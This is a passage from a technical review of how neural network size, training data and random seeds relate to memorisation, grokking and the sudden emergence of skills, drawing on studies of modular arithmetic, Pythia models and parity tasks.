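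In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied what a network stores on each side of such a peak. They used the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions, but trained them on limited datasets. With few examples, the network gave each example its own direction and arranged these directions as a regular polygon. With many examples, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Test loss peaked at dataset sizes in between.

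In this toy model, the switch from storing examples to storing features seems to depend more on the amount of data than on the network running out of room for examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper, tested this by changing the weight decay, which limits how large the weights can grow. The switch stayed at the same dataset size. It came when each feature had occurred about ten times, although the relation was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions.

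### How much can a language model store?

Morris and colleagues (2025) measured the storage capacity of language models in *How much can language models memorize?*. They distinguish the information a model stores about its particular training examples, which they call unintended memorisation, from the information it stores about the process that generated them. To measure unintended memorisation alone, they trained models on random data, which contain no general pattern to learn.

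The number of stored bits follows from the model's predictions. For example, a token chosen at random from 1,024 possibilities carries 10 bits of information. If the trained model assigns the correct token a probability of 1/4, only 2 bits remain unknown, so the model has stored 8. As the dataset grows, the total number of stored bits rises until it levels off at the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they estimate the capacity of GPT-type models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

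When the training data exceeded this capacity, unintended memorisation decreased as the models began to generalise. This supports a link between limited capacity and learning general patterns, but the link depends on the ratio of data to model size. A larger model can memorise more, so it needs more data to reach the point where it begins to generalise.

The figure of 3.6 does not hold in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels on a different family of small transformers and obtained 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how the line was fitted. The true limit could be higher, because these values are what the models achieved on the dataset sizes tested.

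Multiplying a language model's parameter count by the number of bits it can store per parameter gives a rough test of whether it could fit its whole training text. In the original Chinchilla fit, the loss floor L₀ is 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.44 bits. A model could reproduce this unpredictable part of the text only by memorizing it. The table uses this value for every model, although the models tokenize text differently.

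| Model | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Unpredictable part of training text | Share that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 24 billion bits | 732 billion bits | 3% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 47 billion bits | 732 billion bits | 6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 630 billion bits | 732 billion bits | 86% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 252 billion bits | 3,416 billion bits | 7% |

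The largest GPT-3 model comes close only if it used all its capacity for memorisation, leaving none for grammar, facts or arithmetic. At 0.8 bits per parameter, its share would be 19%. The estimate also extrapolates from a measurement on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to a model more than a hundred times as large.

GPT-3's score on two-digit addition rose steeply between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while the share of the training text that would fit in the model rose only from 3% to 6%. The steep rise therefore did not come from crossing a threshold where the model could fit all its data.

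The jamming argument does not rule out poor minima at these sizes either. Even if each of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens counted as a single yes-or-no constraint, the argument would rule them out only above the limit of 4P, which is 1.2 trillion parameters. It also does not show that language models below that size get stuck in poor minima.

### A fitting threshold for one subtask

A narrower threshold would count only the examples of one skill. The simplest version is the size of the smallest network that can fit those examples when it trains on nothing else. The complete table of three-digit sums described earlier would fit into about 3 million parameters at 3.6 bits each, or about 14 million at 0.8. If this were the relevant threshold, every GPT-3 model should have been able to add three-digit numbers.

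The alternative is to define the threshold within a mixture, as the smallest model size at which training on all the data also fits the subtask's examples. Gu and colleagues measured something close to this with their invented biographies, and the result depended on the biographies' share of the training data. Such a threshold is well defined once the mixture and the length of training are fixed, but it is not a property of the subtask alone.

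The number of misclassified examples rises smoothly near the jamming transition, so crossing a subtask threshold might not produce a jump in accuracy. For a skill like addition, the network must also generalise beyond the examples it fits. Grokking experiments address whether it has to fit those examples before it can generalise.

### Two meanings of convergence

The claim that large networks "converge" can mean that training reliably brings them to a low loss. The capacity explanation depends on this meaning. The experiments with student networks support the claim in this sense for small networks, because adding a few neurons often made training succeed consistently where it had frequently failed.

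Separately trained models can also come to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues (2024) argue that as models grow, they represent data in increasingly similar ways. Researchers can test this by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in another. Comparisons between sizes need care because some similarity scores change with network width even when the networks have nothing in common.

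The two kinds of convergence can occur separately. Two networks stuck in the same poor minimum represent every input alike, yet both have a high loss. Conversely, a linear model with 100 features can fit 40 examples exactly in infinitely many ways, so two such models can both reach zero training loss and still make different predictions on new inputs. So evidence that large models have similar representations cannot show that adding parameters makes training succeed on a rare skill.

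## Is grokking a capacity threshold?

Grokking is a jump in generalisation during training, while the network's size stays fixed, so the network cannot be crossing a size threshold when it starts to generalise. Size could still affect whether a network groks, how long grokking takes, and whether the network can learn the task.

### The original experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic modulo a prime number p, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1. For example, 3/2 is 5 modulo 7, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. Each network trained on part of a table and had to predict the rest.

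In the best-known example from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network with about 400,000 parameters, not counting embeddings, learned division modulo 97 from half of the entries in the division table. It fitted these entries almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. It showed almost no sign of generalising for the first 100,000 steps. Of the training methods the paper compared, weight decay did the most to help networks generalise from less data.

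Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their transformer had one layer and learned addition modulo 113. It represented each number as an angle on several circles, as if on clock faces with hands of different speeds. To add a and b, it combined their angles, then gave each possible answer c a score close to

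Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over the network's frequencies k, which set how fast each hand turns. If c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. With the single frequency k = 1, an answer off by 1 would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from the right answer's 1. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by 1 scores −1.97.

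This circuit formed gradually. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Over the next 8,000 epochs, the circuit grew steadily, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed most of what the network had memorised. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit's growth by deleting the five frequencies from the network's output and measuring how much worse the network did on the training pairs.

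The network was therefore always large enough for the circuit, and contained most of it before the jump. An explanation of grokking has to account for why training moves from one solution that fits the data to another, and why this takes so long.

### Shrinking weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain the delay in *Omnigrok* by the norm of the weights, w, which is the length of the list of weights when treated as a vector. At a large norm, a network can easily fit its training data with a solution that fails elsewhere. Around some smaller norm, w_c, the solutions that fit the training data also generalise. A network that starts with a large norm, w₀, fits its training data quickly, and weight decay then shrinks its weights at a rate γ:

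w(t) = w₀ e^(−γt)

The norm reaches w_c after a time

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay rate γ doubles the grokking delay, while doubling the initial weight norm lengthens the delay by only 0.69/γ. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, text and molecules by starting networks with unusually large weights.

Later measurements support part of this account. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the weights of 20 networks that learned modular arithmetic. Fourteen had a substantial delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In all fourteen, the weight norm fell during the delay, to a median of 0.42 times its earlier value. According to the formula, a fall of that size should take 0.87/γ. Networks whose weights shrank faster also generalised sooner.

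The timing fits less well. With AdamW, the training algorithm in these runs, γ is the learning rate multiplied by the weight-decay setting, so doubling either should halve the delay. In Kataria's fit to 297 runs, doubling the learning rate shortened the time to generalisation by 29%, and doubling the weight decay shortened it by 36%. These times include the steps before the network had fitted its training data, which may explain part of the difference.

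### Competition between circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency* that a network contains two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. They say weight decay favours the generalising circuit because it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The memorising circuit forms first because training finds it faster.

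A simplified version shows how the competition works. In a network with two layers of weights, the output grows with the square of the weights' size. To raise the right answer's score by z above the others, a circuit therefore needs a squared norm proportional to z, say cz. If the memorising circuit supplies z_mem and the generalising one z_gen, the penalty from weight decay is proportional to

c_mem z_mem + c_gen z_gen

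For a fixed total score, the weight penalty is lowest when the circuit with the smaller c produces the whole score. c_mem rises with the size of the dataset because there are more examples to memorise, while c_gen stays about the same. The two are equal at some critical dataset size, above which weight decay favours generalising.

Varma and colleagues drew two predictions from this and confirmed both. If a network that has grokked continues training on a dataset below the critical size, it should lose its ability to generalise, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network should generalise late and only partly, because neither circuit has a clear advantage. Ungrokking is strong evidence against capacity as the cause of the jump, because the network loses the skill when only the data have changed and its number of parameters has stayed the same.

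### Volume at low loss

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, compares solutions by how much room there is around them. Take a point with a low loss and measure the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is higher by at most ε. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1)

The number λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that has less influence on the volume. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so more weight settings do almost as well as the best one. λ is N/2 in an ordinary valley, where the loss curves upwards in all N directions, and it is smaller if the loss stays flat in some of them. For example, the network with loss (uv − 1)² has two weights, and its loss is zero along the whole curve uv = 1. The loss stays below ε in a strip around this curve whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, compared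 with 1 for an ordinary valley with two weights.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each region of weight settings according to how well the settings in it explain n training examples. A region with average loss L has a free energy of about

F = nL + λ ln n

and a lower free energy means a higher probability. Between two regions with the same loss, the odds favour the one with the smaller coefficient by about n^(λ₁−λ₂) to 1. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are a million to one. If the generalising solution has the smaller coefficient, a Bayesian learner with enough data will prefer it even though both solutions fit the training data.

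The theory does not predict how long the move takes, because its n is the number of examples, which is constant during grokking, and because gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore use the theory only to rank the solutions, and they track the move by experiment. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, with 100 different seeds, and estimated λ from the training data alone. On average, λ rose to a peak and then fell. As it fell, accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply, while training accuracy hardly changed.

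The fall in λ was measured, but the formulas in the same paper do not clearly predict it. For a generalising network with K hidden neurons, λ is K(3p − 1)/2, or about 81,000 for these networks. For a memorising one, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,800 to 27,000. The generalising solution would have the smaller λ only if it effectively used at most a third of its neurons. The comparison is also uneven because the memorising formula treats the hidden layer as frozen. When Cullen and colleagues varied the width, the final λ grew in proportion to it, so the wider networks did not simply contain the small network's solution plus spare neurons.

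In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the change in free energy predicts the delay before grokking. He trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs modulo 53, and 168 grokked. The change in free energy was related to the delay but explained little of its variation. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the change, which makes the direction of the relation hard to interpret. When he repeated the test on 60 toy superposition networks, the direction of the slope depended on how he detected the jumps, and he called the result inconclusive. For now, the local learning coefficient is a useful indicator of grokking but predicts its timing poorly.

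In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) report that for addition modulo 41, generalising solutions lie in steep valleys and memorising ones in flat valleys, the opposite of a common simplification. A training step is stable only if the valley is not too steep for the step size, and the steepest direction at the generalising solution was 721 times too steep for the steps at the start of training. AdamW takes smaller steps when recent gradients have been large, and Acharya and Dhakal argue that generalisation is delayed until gradients build up enough to shrink the steps.

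This does not necessarily contradict singular learning theory, because steepness and volume are different quantities. With two weights, x and y, the loss 100x² is much steeper than x² + y², but it is flat along y, so its λ is 1/2 instead of 1. In Cullen and colleagues' runs, λ continued to fall after the networks had generalised, while the total curvature rose.

### Three regimes as networks grow

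None of these accounts directly covers what happens when a network has more parameters. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo ten primes from 97 to 139. They trained each network on half of its prime's division table for up to 5,000 epochs, with ten seeds for each combination of width and prime.

They found three regimes:

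- Small networks underfit, with low accuracy on both training pairs and unseen pairs.
- Medium networks learned both at about the same time, without a delay.
- Large networks fitted the training pairs first and generalised later, so they grokked.

Grokking may start when a network becomes large enough to memorise its training data. For p = 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible divisions, and half of them, 6,328, are training pairs. The vocabulary has 115 tokens, 113 for the numbers and two for the symbols, so storing a random answer takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, and storing all the answers takes about 43,300 bits. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured on random data, this requires about 55,000 parameters, or a width of 38.

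The boundary between the first two regimes lies somewhat below this size. It behaves like a capacity threshold, since networks below it fail even on their training pairs, but it is lower than the size needed to store the table. The fit of generalisation times includes networks so small that the table would take up to 2.75 times their estimated capacity. For p = 113, the smallest of these has about 20,000 parameters. Networks this small cannot have memorised all the answers, so those that succeeded must have found a more compact rule, which shows that a network can generalise without first memorising its training examples.

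The lower boundary also depends partly on the 5,000-epoch training limit. Smaller networks took longer to generalise, so some that failed might have succeeded with more training.

### A race between memorising and generalising

Grokking started well above 55,000 parameters. Networks large enough to memorise the whole table still generalised without a delay, so having the capacity to memorise did not mean that training led to memorisation.

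Song and Ye explain the onset of grokking by comparing two training times. They measured how long each network took to generalise on the division task (T_gen) and how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equally large set of random examples (T_mem). If T_gen is shorter, the network learns the division rule before it can memorise the training examples. If T_mem is shorter, it memorises the examples first and learns the rule later, which is grokking.

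The average times approximately followed two formulas:

T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · N^(−1.11)

T_mem ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

Here f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the training answers would fill. Larger networks do both faster, but memorisation speeds up much more steeply at first, because f falls as the network grows. The table applies the formulas to p = 113.

| Parameters, N | Share of capacity filled, f | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
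|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 100% | over 5,000 | 520 |
| 100,000 | 55% | over 5,000 | 270 |
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 23% | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 11% | 16 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 7 | 21 |

The times taken to memorise and to generalise cross at about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed to store the table. Above that size, a gap appears between them because memorising becomes faster, not because generalising becomes harder. A network with a million parameters generalises after about 21 epochs, far sooner than one with 100,000 parameters, but only the larger network groks.

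Across the ten primes, the measured crossing and the onset of grokking had a rank correlation of 0.988. The crossing also predicted the onset better than the size needed to store the table did. The onset was typically about 32% below the crossing, possibly because a partly learned rule helps a network fit its training pairs faster than it could fit random ones.

The evidence covers only ten primes, and Song and Ye calculated T_gen and the delay from the same accuracy curves, so the two are not independent. For modular addition and multiplication, the onset was about 60% below the crossing, so the prediction needs a separate correction for each task. Tests with deeper networks were inconclusive because both the onset and the crossing were identifiable in only 2 of 25 cases.

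Their definition of grokking is also much weaker than the original one. They counted a network size as grokking if, in all ten seeds, the network reached 98% accuracy on unseen pairs at least one epoch after reaching 99% on training pairs. For p = 113, networks with about 138,000 parameters met this test, and their shortest delay was two epochs, or about 26 weight updates. For p = 139, the shortest delay in networks with 1.6 million parameters was around ten epochs. Power and colleagues saw a delay of nearly a million steps. The race explains which process finishes first in these experiments, but it may not explain delays that long.

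### How a training limit can look like a size threshold

The formula for T_gen also shows how a jump over training can look like a jump over size. Suppose a researcher trains networks of many sizes on division modulo 113 and stops every run after 100 epochs. On average, only networks with more than about 240,000 parameters will have generalised. If the runs last 200 epochs, the apparent threshold falls to 130,000 parameters, and at 400 epochs it falls to 69,000. The smaller networks could learn the rule but needed more training.

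### A prediction for larger primes

The two formulas imply that grokking should disappear for large primes. The number of answers to memorise grows roughly as the square of p, so as p rises, memorisation slows and the crossing moves to larger networks. For a given prime, the formulas also predict a second crossing at very large sizes, where T_mem has almost stopped falling but T_gen continues to fall and becomes the shorter of the two again. Consistent grokking should happen only between the two crossings, which move closer together as p rises and meet at p ≈ 168. For larger primes, generalising should be faster than memorising at every network size.

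Song and Ye tested the prediction on larger primes with ten seeds. Five network sizes had a delay in every seed at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes they tested did at p = 193, 197 and 199. Grokking therefore faded out later than predicted, though within the estimate's uncertainty range of 149 to 193.

The criterion makes the disappearance of grokking look more complete than it was. At p = 197, one model size had a delay in eight of ten seeds but did not count as grokking because the other two seeds had none. Running more seeds makes it more likely that at least one will have no delay. The two times also crossed in direct measurements at six primes from 173 to 197, where the formulas predicted no crossing.

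Reducing the training data at p = 197 gave a more convincing result. With half of the table, no network size grokked consistently. If the race explanation is right, grokking should return with a smaller training set, which is easier to memorise. It did, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. The same network can therefore grok or generalise immediately, depending on how much it has to memorise.

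Acharya and Dhakal found a similar pattern when they varied the modulus and kept a different type of network at a fixed width of 128. Networks failed below a modulus of 23, grokked between 29 and 59, and generalised immediately from 67 upwards. Acharya and Dhakal explain the immediate generalisation by the size of the lookup table needed for memorising, which grows with the square of the modulus while the general rule stays compact. A shortage of examples is a simpler explanation for the failures at small moduli than the lack of capacity they propose, since the whole table for a modulus of 17 has only 289 entries. A lack of capacity is unlikely because the same networks learned larger moduli.

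### Does extra width shorten the wait?

Kataria's larger experiment compared size with other influences on the time to generalisation. It covered 384 combinations of task, width, learning rate, weight decay and share of the table used for training. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (which have no attention) with two hidden layers and about 100,000 to 960,000 parameters. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within 150,000 steps.

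In a power law fitted to these runs, the time to generalisation was proportional to H^(−0.27), where H is the width. Wider networks therefore generalise sooner, and doubling the width shortens the wait by about 17%. This agrees with the "naive expectation that larger models should generalize faster", although the paper states that the result "contradicts" it. The effect is only smaller than one might expect. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and comes from only three widths, so its exact value is uncertain.

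Doubling a network's width also makes each training step take about four times as much computation. The wider network needs fewer steps to generalise, but still uses about 3.3 times as much computation in total. If computation is limited, the smaller network generalises first.

The amount of data mattered far more than width. Doubling the share of the table used for training cut the time by about three quarters. Weight decay affected whether networks generalised at all. Nearly all did at settings of 1.0 or above, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Most of the networks that failed at 0.1 were large enough to succeed at the higher settings, so their failures were not due to capacity.

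The two studies differ on how much size helps. In Song and Ye's fit, a tenfold increase in parameters shortens the time to generalisation by a factor of about 13, but in Kataria's the factor is only about 1.5. The networks and training methods were different, so the gap could have several causes. One possibility is that some of the transformers were close to the lower size boundary, where extra parameters may help most, while most of the perceptrons were probably well above it.

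### Is grokking a true phase transition?

Researchers often compare grokking to a phase transition such as freezing. In physics, a true phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system it is rounded, but it sharpens in a characteristic way as the system grows, whereas a smooth change stays rounded at every size.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for this sharpening in modular addition. The "size" in their title is the modulus p. They varied p from 53 to 397 and kept the transformer's width at 128, because changing the width would change the model as well as the scale of the problem. For each p, they varied the share of the addition table used for training and ran 50 seeds at each share.

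As an order parameter, they measured how much of the variation in a network's internal activations lay along its five strongest directions compared with all the others. This ratio, m (on a logarithmic scale), is large when a network has organised its activations into a few patterns. From its values across seeds they calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets are averages. At a phase transition, the curves of U for different system sizes should cross at about the same point. They did so when training used about 39% of the table, and a second, more detailed set of runs put the crossing at about 42%.

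The variation between seeds also peaked near the transition, and the peak grew with p. The peak should grow without limit at a true transition but level off if the change is smooth. Unlimited growth fit the data better, but Bi and colleagues compared it with only one simple formula for levelling off. They could not determine whether the transition is abrupt, like freezing, or continuous, like the loss of magnetism in heated iron. At the largest moduli, U became negative, which suggests an abrupt transition, but the seeds did not split into two separate groups, as they should if the transition is abrupt.

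These results are evidence of a real boundary between networks that generalise and networks that do not, at least for this task. But the boundary is in the amount of training data, and Bi and colleagues measured it at the end of training, so we can infer little from it about the speed of the jump. The results also give no evidence of a threshold in parameter count, which hardly changed.

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) varied the parameter count from 6,635 to 115,003 in transformers learning addition modulo 59. For each gradient, he simulated how far a disturbance would spread from weight to weight, then fitted how the largest spread grew with parameter count. The exponent was about 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, so the gradients changed consistently around the jump. However, he aligned the networks by the moment each one grokked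 and left out those that never did. This makes the jump easier to compare across network sizes, but it removes the information needed to find a size threshold.

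## Why do networks of the same size gain a skill at different times, or never?

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can still differ in their random seed. For some skills, the seed determines whether a network succeeds or fails completely. Most studies of size include only one network per size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

### Scores that cluster high or low

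Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test used 40, so the networks had to generalize to longer sums. To make this feasible, the researchers added hints that labelled each digit's position and had the networks write the answers backwards.

At many sizes, the networks' scores formed two separate groups, one low and one high, and larger networks were more likely to be in the high group. The most common score jumped at a particular size, while the average score and the share of networks that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually. Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups when they measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

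An invented example shows how chance can produce an apparent size threshold. Suppose a network either learns a skill perfectly or scores zero, and the probability that it learns the skill rises from 10% to 90% with size. The last two columns give possible results for two researchers who each train one network of each size.

| Parameters | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | First researcher | Second researcher |
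|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 million | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 million | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 million | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 million | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Both researchers see a sudden jump, but at different sizes, and the average has no jump. With these probabilities, training one network at each size gives a single jump from zero to perfect 57% of the time. In another 41% of cases, a larger network fails even though a smaller one succeeded.

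A larger network is not always more likely to gain a skill. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to count and tested them on sequences up to twice as long as those in training. Widening the four-layer networks lowered the share that succeeded over part of the range of widths, then raised it again, although the successful networks kept getting better.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers simulated separate runs. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. Runs in one group scored near zero because the model did not answer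 in the required format, while runs in the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All runs of the larger model scored around or above that level.

This comparison isolates the effect of size less well than the addition experiment does. The larger model trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not explain the whole difference. The smaller model was also large enough to learn the format, since it reached the guessing level in every run where MMLU made up more than 20% of the mixture.

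### When language models learn to copy

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same variation in Pythia models, which are trained on ordinary text. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers could also see when a skill appeared.

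In the main task, the prompt is a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. The point of emergence is the first moment at which the model gives the right token the highest probability, estimated as the midpoint between two checkpoints. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to copy the string. Among the smaller models, some seeds succeeded and others still failed at the end of training. Larger models learned earlier on average, but models of the same size learned at widely different times.

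*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post that accompanies the paper, describes an abrupt change within one training run. On a single prompt, the probability that a 410-million-parameter model gave the right token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. The probability rose at different times for other prompts on the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

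The pattern held for three more tasks, including indirect object identification, in which a model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Earlier research had found this skill in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, but most Pythia seeds of about that size lacked it.

To find out what changed when the skill emerged, the researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, then passes on a weighted sum of their contents. A sparse attention pattern puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

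Baherwani and colleagues took a head's attention pattern from just after the skill emerged and inserted it into the same head at the previous checkpoint, leaving that checkpoint's weights unchanged. They did this for every head and then inserted the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together. The earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. In the copying task, the heads that mattered attended either to the previous token or to the token the model had to copy.

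This is causal evidence that the attention patterns were the last thing the model needed to gain the skill. It does less to explain why the skill took so long to appear, because the two checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart. Other parts of the model may have needed most of the preceding training to develop.

### Why training waits on a plateau

Researchers can intervene in small transformers from the first training step. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. Every batch contained new examples, so memorising them would not have helped. The network soon got the first answer right, which is just a copy of the first number, but the loss barely fell between about steps 50 and 150. Attention to the right numbers grew steadily during this plateau, before the loss dropped.

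Multiplying the attention on the right positions by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When Gopalani and Hu instead fixed the attention layer and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) at their fully trained values, the remaining layers learned without a significant plateau. Supplying the trained embeddings alone, or the trained feedforward layer, did not remove the plateau. Attention was therefore the bottleneck, but the experiments did not show why it developed so slowly.

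Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derive an explanation for a simpler network. Its input is a list of T vectors, each made of d random numbers, and the right answer depends only on the last vector. The network has to learn where to look and how to turn that vector into the answer. Let α be the attention on the last vector, Δ the lead of its attention score over the others, and w the alignment of the output weights with the correct ones. While α is small, their equations reduce to approximately

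dw/dt = α/√d

dΔ/dt = αw/√d

α = e^Δ/T

At the start, w is zero, so the gradient of the loss doesn't shift attention towards the last vector. The output weights improve first, but slowly, because that vector makes up only 1/T of their input. As w grows, attention starts to shift, and then both the output weights and the attention change faster.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives Δ = w²/2, and the rest follows by integration. For T = 512 and d = 64, the approximation gives these values, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

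| Time | Alignment w | Attention on the right vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.22% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.32% |
| 4,900 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 5,100 | 3 | 18% |

Attention increases more in the last 200 units of time than in the first 4,900. The wait is proportional to T√d, so doubling the input length T doubles the wait. In simulations of the same network, Zucchet and colleagues found that the wait grew as T^0.99 and d^0.49, very close to the exponents of 1 and 0.5 in the formula. Ordinary two-layer transformers also waited longer when T or d was larger, but with different exponents. If the relevant vector appears B times in the input, the wait in the simple network is divided by B, because more of the initial attention falls on that vector.

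### Width as more lottery tickets

The simple network always starts at the same point, so it explains the delay but not why seeds differ. Parity tasks, like the 500 that Michaud and colleagues combined in one dataset, show how the starting weights can matter. In each task, the network must determine whether the sum of k particular bits out of n is odd or even, which gives gradient descent very little signal. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) note in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that a gradient step has a correlation of only about n^(−k) with most of the possible parities.

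They use this to prove a limit for gradient descent with noisy gradients. A network with N parameters cannot learn every such parity with a probability above δ unless

N·t/τ² > (δ/2)·C(n, k)

t is the number of training steps, τ is the error in the measured gradients, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. Reducing the error to τ takes about 1/τ² examples. More parameters, steps or examples can therefore make up for a shortage of the others, but a network short of all three can succeed only by luck. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, and about 1.3 million ways to choose 3 out of 200. The formula is a necessary condition, but a network that meets it can still fail.

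A wider network is more likely to learn the parity because each hidden neuron starts with different random weights, and a few start with weights that make the relevant bits easier to find. In one case that Edelman and colleagues analyse, each neuron starts with connections to s of the n input bits, chosen at random. The chance that these include all k relevant bits is roughly (s/n)^k. If s is a fifth of n and k is 4, this is 0.16%. A network with 100 neurons has a 15% chance of containing at least one such neuron, one with 1,000 has an 80% chance, and one with 3,000 has a 99% chance. Computing the parity takes several such neurons, but the chance of having enough also rises with width.

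The researchers tested this in about 200,000 training runs, 50 for each combination of width, dataset size and task. The share of successful runs rose with width in every setting, apart from small differences that chance could explain. For some dataset sizes, increasing the width alone raised it from 0% to 100%. Someone who trained only one network per width at those dataset sizes would also see a jump as width increased, although the narrow networks may have failed only because they had too few lucky neurons.

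A smaller experiment supports this interpretation. Edelman and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons, kept only the five with the largest weights, reset those weights to their original starting values and trained the five neurons again. This network improved quickly, whereas most five-neuron networks with new random weights did not, so the difference came from the starting weights, not the size.

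### More heads or wider heads

Attention heads may act as lottery tickets too. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with a task called a sparse linear map. The network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each the parity of its own fixed set of three input bits. A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the outputs one at a time, each in a jump after a plateau. In one of these jumps, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the right bits for a single output. Networks trained from different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

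The task was hardest when each output depended on about half the input bits. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8, so *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* describes training as a search through possible patterns. With 32 input bits, networks almost always failed within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or all of them.

Adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. To separate the effect of the number of heads from that of the network's width, Baherwani and colleagues kept the width at 128 and divided it among 1 to 128 heads. Many narrow heads did better than a few wide ones, even though the attention layer had the same number of weights in each case.

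Heads can also be too narrow. In a second task, the network had to infer which of many rules had produced a sequence by looking at the earlier part of it. With 128 heads of width 1, the network learned much more slowly and ended with a slightly higher loss, probably because each head couldn't carry enough information about the rule.

Adding layers made the linear map harder to learn, even though it increased the number of parameters. One-layer networks learned the map reliably, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps. The researchers suggest that stacking attention layers makes a single sparse pattern harder to express directly.

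### Better odds and a shorter wait

Some Pythia models learned to copy while others of the same size, trained with different random seeds, did not, so those failures cannot have come from a lack of expressive capacity. Larger models were more likely to learn the skill and usually learned it sooner.

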